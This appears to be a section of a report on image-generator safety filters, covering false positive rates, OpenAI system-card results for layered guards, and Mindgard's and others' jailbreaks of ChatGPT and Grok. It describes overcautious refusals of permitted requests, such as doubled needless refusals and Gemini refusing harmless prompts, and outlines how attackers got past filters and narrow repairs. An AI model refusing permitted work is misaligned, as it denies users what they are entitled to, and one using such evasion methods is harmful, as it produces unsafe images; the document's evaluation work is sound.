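Most of the false positive rates above were measured on short photo captions, which lack the artists' names and style terms found in many real prompts. In a test set from *DiffGuard* (2024), MS COCO prompts average 11 words and prompts from the online gallery Lexica average 17. The Lexica example ends with a string of terms such as "hyperrealistic", while the MS COCO example only describes a woman and some doughnuts.

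A guard could learn to treat those style terms as a sign of unsafe content. One of SafeGuider's published unsafe examples names a digital artist and an art website, while its harmless examples are plain sentences. A developer can't tell from a false positive rate of 0.15% on MS COCO captions whether the guard has made this mistake, and would need to test it on harmless prompts that credit the same artists. The dialect audit found a similar blind spot for harmless prompts in other varieties of English.

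Li, Wu and colleagues also tested guards on 1,600 prompts from OVERT, the collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the NSFW text classifier blocked 38% of them, GuardT2I 33%, Latent Guard 16% and CSTI 5%. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, CSTI blocked 8%. The trainable guards, including CSTI, had first adapted to 200 other OVERT prompts. There is no result from before that adaptation, so it isn't clear how much the extra examples helped.

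These rates are probably higher than a service would see in practice, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose prompts for OVERT that cause false alarms. They ran each candidate prompt eight times through Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and pictures, and kept the ones it refused often enough. Some of the prompts may also deserve to be blocked, since human checks confirmed that more than 92% in each category, but not all, were harmless.

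A realistic estimate has to combine several kinds of prompts in the proportions that a service receives. Suppose 90% of its harmless prompts are plain descriptions, 8% contain artists' names and style terms, and 2% merely sound dangerous. With invented false positive rates, the calculation might look like this for 99,000 harmless prompts:

| Kind of harmless prompt | Number | FPR (%) | Wrongly blocked |
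|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 89,100 | 0.2 | 178 |
| Artists' names and style terms | 7,920 | 3 | 238 |
| Sounds dangerous | 1,980 | 30 | 594 |
| All | 99,000 | 1.02 | 1,010 |

Testing only on plain descriptions would give an estimate of 198 wrongly blocked prompts, about a fifth of the actual number. More than half of the errors come from the 2% of prompts that sound dangerous. Retraining on attack data could easily raise the error rate on those prompts without changing the result on photo captions.

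## Commercial image services: repairing filters after a reported failure

Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the safety filters in their image services private, so outsiders can't retrain them or inspect an update. Most public evidence comes from system cards, which are safety documents that companies publish with new models, and from security researchers who report a failure and later test the service again.

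### Red-team conversations as a permanent test

In March 2025, OpenAI built an image generator into GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three layers of protection. The chat model could refuse to start the image generator. If it did not refuse, text and image classifiers checked the request. The finished image then went to classifiers for child sexual abuse material and to a "reasoning monitor", a vision-language model trained to apply OpenAI's content policies.

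Outside red-teamers tried to get past these guards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test it could rerun after any change. It generated thousands more conversations from its written policies and assembled a third set to resemble real use. OpenAI describes all three as tests and doesn't mention training a guard on them.

The table shows failures in percent, first with only the prompt and picture checks and then with the chat model's refusals added.

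| Test set | Unsafe output, checks only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Needless refusals, checks only | Needless refusals, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In the human red-teamers' conversations, the chat model prevented about a third of the unsafe outputs by refusing requests, but this more than doubled the rate of needless refusals. OpenAI doesn't state how many conversations in each set asked for allowed content, so readers can't work out from these rates how many extra refusals there were for each unsafe picture prevented.

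The full system needlessly refused 14.4% of the time on the human red-teamers' set and 0.7% of the time on the real-world set. The red-teamers' permitted requests probably come close to breaking a rule, like the prompts in OVERT.

Unsafe output was highest in the real-world set, which is surprising, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The developers may have tuned the guards using prompts like those of the red-teamers. The real-world set may also contain more borderline requests, which the guards and the automatic grader classify differently.

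The extra refusals blocked acceptable requests most often for violent, abusive and hateful pictures. On the human red-teamers' set, they cut unsafe output in this category from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised needless refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic pictures, unsafe output fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and needless refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction and art, and hateful symbols in critical or educational settings, so whether to refuse often depends on context, which the chat model may have judged too strictly.

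OpenAI deliberately accepted false alarms from another safeguard, a classifier used to detect children in uploaded pictures. At launch, users could not edit realistic photographs of children. The classifier caught 97% of 1,113 pictures of children, but only 80% of the pictures it flagged showed a child. That works out to about 1,080 correct flags and 270 false alarms, many of them presumably pictures of young-looking adults.

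To detect child sexual abuse material, OpenAI used tools from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. One matches uploads against known material, and another looks for new material in uploads and generated images. A service can use a specialist's classifier like this to detect images that it can't collect and train on itself.

### What each layer catches

By April 2026, the safeguards had changed somewhat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes text classifiers that check the request first, and a reasoning model that checks everything entering the image generator and then checks the finished image.

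To test the layers separately, OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 prompts designed to break its rules. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted how many of the unsafe pictures each layer would have caught. It tested both the ordinary "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before drawing. Thinking mode produced so few unsafe pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once.

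The counts below follow from OpenAI's totals.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

An unsafe picture that gets past one layer has nearly the usual chance of being caught by the other. In instant mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of the unsafe pictures and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If those misses were unrelated, the layers would both miss 2.9% of the pictures (12.7% × 22.8%), or about 20. They both missed 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58.

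Thinking mode produced unsafe pictures less than a third as often as instant mode, but the guards missed 12.5% of them, compared with 3.9% in instant mode. The share of all pictures that were unsafe and undetected was therefore almost the same, 0.87% in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode.

OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones. This probably removes the obvious cases and leaves the well-disguised ones, which would explain why the prompt layer's catch rate fell from 77% to 48%. So a guard can appear to get worse when only the generator has improved. To find out whether retraining helped, a developer has to test the old and new guards on pictures from the same generator.

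OpenAI summarises these results as more than 99% "safe output" in both modes. That figure counts every blocked image as safe, so needless blocking doesn't lower it.

### A new model and a new test

ChatGPT Images 2.5 followed in September 2026 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. A language model now checks the request at the first stage. The guards also check an uploaded picture together with the prompt, to catch edits that are harmful only when the two are combined. In OpenAI's tests on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, an unsafe picture reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0.

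These improvements could be due to chance. OpenAI tested the differences in how often unsafe pictures were shown, overall and by category, and none was statistically significant. Some categories are very small. The rate for extremism fell from 2.56% to zero, which fits a change from one prompt to none out of 39. The rate for sexual content fell from 2.07% to 0.52% with Sunburst, which fits a change from four prompts to one out of 193.

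The 1.64% rate for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the 0.87% from April. The prompts, the grading, or the system itself must have changed, so a reader can't track progress by comparing the headline numbers in successive system cards.

Safety depends on the guards far more for sexual content than for violence. With Sunburst, 83.1% of the prompts about violence and gore led to a safe picture, and the guards blocked 16.3%. Only 10.4% of the sexual prompts led to a safe picture, and the guards blocked 89.1%. A new way past the guards is therefore likely to do more damage with sexual requests, because the generator itself seldom produces a safe picture from them.

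In both 2026 system cards, OpenAI writes that it improved its reasoning model through "new training to address the feedback we've collected". This is the closest it comes to describing retraining on reported failures. It doesn't say whether the feedback includes red-team prompts, how many examples it used, or whether it added matched safe examples.

A low failure rate can still mean many unsafe pictures. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in 10,000 of those came from a prompt as difficult as the ones in the September test, about 4,400 unsafe pictures a week would reach users at Sunburst's failure rate.

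### The Mindgard reports

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported failures in ChatGPT's image safeguards twice in the first half of 2026. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) covers both cases.

In February, Mindgard described a way to get nude pictures from ChatGPT and to put the faces of public figures on them. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then altered the prompt and still got concerning pictures.

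The second report went to OpenAI in May. A simple prompt had led ChatGPT to produce graphic violent and sexual pictures, though the prompt did not explicitly ask for them. Mindgard published the finding on June 22, apparently without a response from OpenAI. When the BBC asked about it afterwards, OpenAI said it uses multiple safeguards against such content.

OpenAI also told news outlets that it was investigating and had already added safeguards against similar prompts, according to Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images*. It was still working on changing how ChatGPT itself responds to such requests. That change could be more durable than the safeguards because it would remove the behaviour that the prompts exploited, however an attacker worded them.

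In July, Mindgard found that the same attack worked on SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026). SpaceXAI did not respond to questions. A repair at OpenAI evidently does not protect users of another company's generator, even when it has the same weakness. If companies shared their red-team findings, each could test its own safeguards before an attack spread.

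The February case looks like a narrow repair that stops the reported prompt but not a variant. The text-matching patterns that Peng and colleagues tested on chat models had the same weakness. But the outcome doesn't show what OpenAI changed. It may have blocked certain wordings, lowered a threshold, or retrained a guard on too few examples. The repair may even have worked fairly well. If it cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, a persistent researcher would still get through. Mindgard would have needed to measure success rates before and after the repair to distinguish a weak repair from a good but imperfect one.

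### Checking a repair from outside

When Axios tried the prompt on Grok, the chatbot refused repeatedly. Mindgard's explanation was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. The two accounts are compatible. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, 20 attempts will all fail 36% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 refusals without a single success. A journalist who sees a few refusals knows that the attack doesn't work every time, but can't conclude that the company has fixed the filter.

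Even measured failure rates are unreliable when they come from too few attempts. Malwarebytes cites a test in which Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In a second round five days later, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%), but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance.

Repeating the original prompt shows only whether the service now blocks that prompt. An outside tester would learn more by adding reworded versions, prompts that apply the same trick to other subjects, and harmless prompts of a similar form. The reworded versions would show whether the filter blocks only the original wording, and the harmless prompts would show whether it now refuses too much.

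A new model doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In October 2026, researchers at White Circle found that recent OpenAI and Google models could still be led to produce nude pictures, according to *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026), though both companies have publicly committed to preventing non-consensual intimate images.

### Quick blocks and what they cost

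After an embarrassing report, a company can block a name or subject almost immediately, while retraining a safety filter takes longer. However, the block usually stops harmless requests too.

For its DALL·E models, OpenAI used technical measures intended to prevent any picture of a public figure. These ruled out deceptive pictures, but also satire and illustrations for history lessons. With the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025, OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures, subject to its rules on violence, hate, erotic content and illicit activities. It also let public figures opt out.

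The newer approach works only if its guards can judge what a picture shows. A complete block on public figures might have stopped the face-swapped nudes that Mindgard produced in February 2026. OpenAI gave up that protection to allow many legitimate pictures, which is probably good for most public figures but bad for those whose faces were used in the nudes.

In the same release, OpenAI introduced a different broad block, refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist. It called this a conservative approach while it learned how artists and other creative users worked with the tool. A company can similarly use a broad block as a temporary repair, provided it replaces the block once it has trained a filter to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

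Users often can't tell which kind of repair a company has made. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints about a late-August update to Google's Gemini app. Users wrote that the app refused harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, apparently because it reacted to single words. The release notes mentioned only model improvements. The app's average Play Store rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed the update.

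This is weak evidence about image guards because people who complain aren't a representative sample and the examples concern text. The AI Downside also cites a red-team report that Google's filters blocked harmless creative work while letting explicit pictures through. But that report dates from August 9, more than two weeks before the update, so it can't show how the new filters perform.

A measured rate of needless refusals would show whether such complaints are justified. OpenAI published one in 2025, but neither of its 2026 system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 includes one. If each of the 4 billion weekly images corresponds to roughly one request, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in that rate would add about 4 million needless refusals a week.
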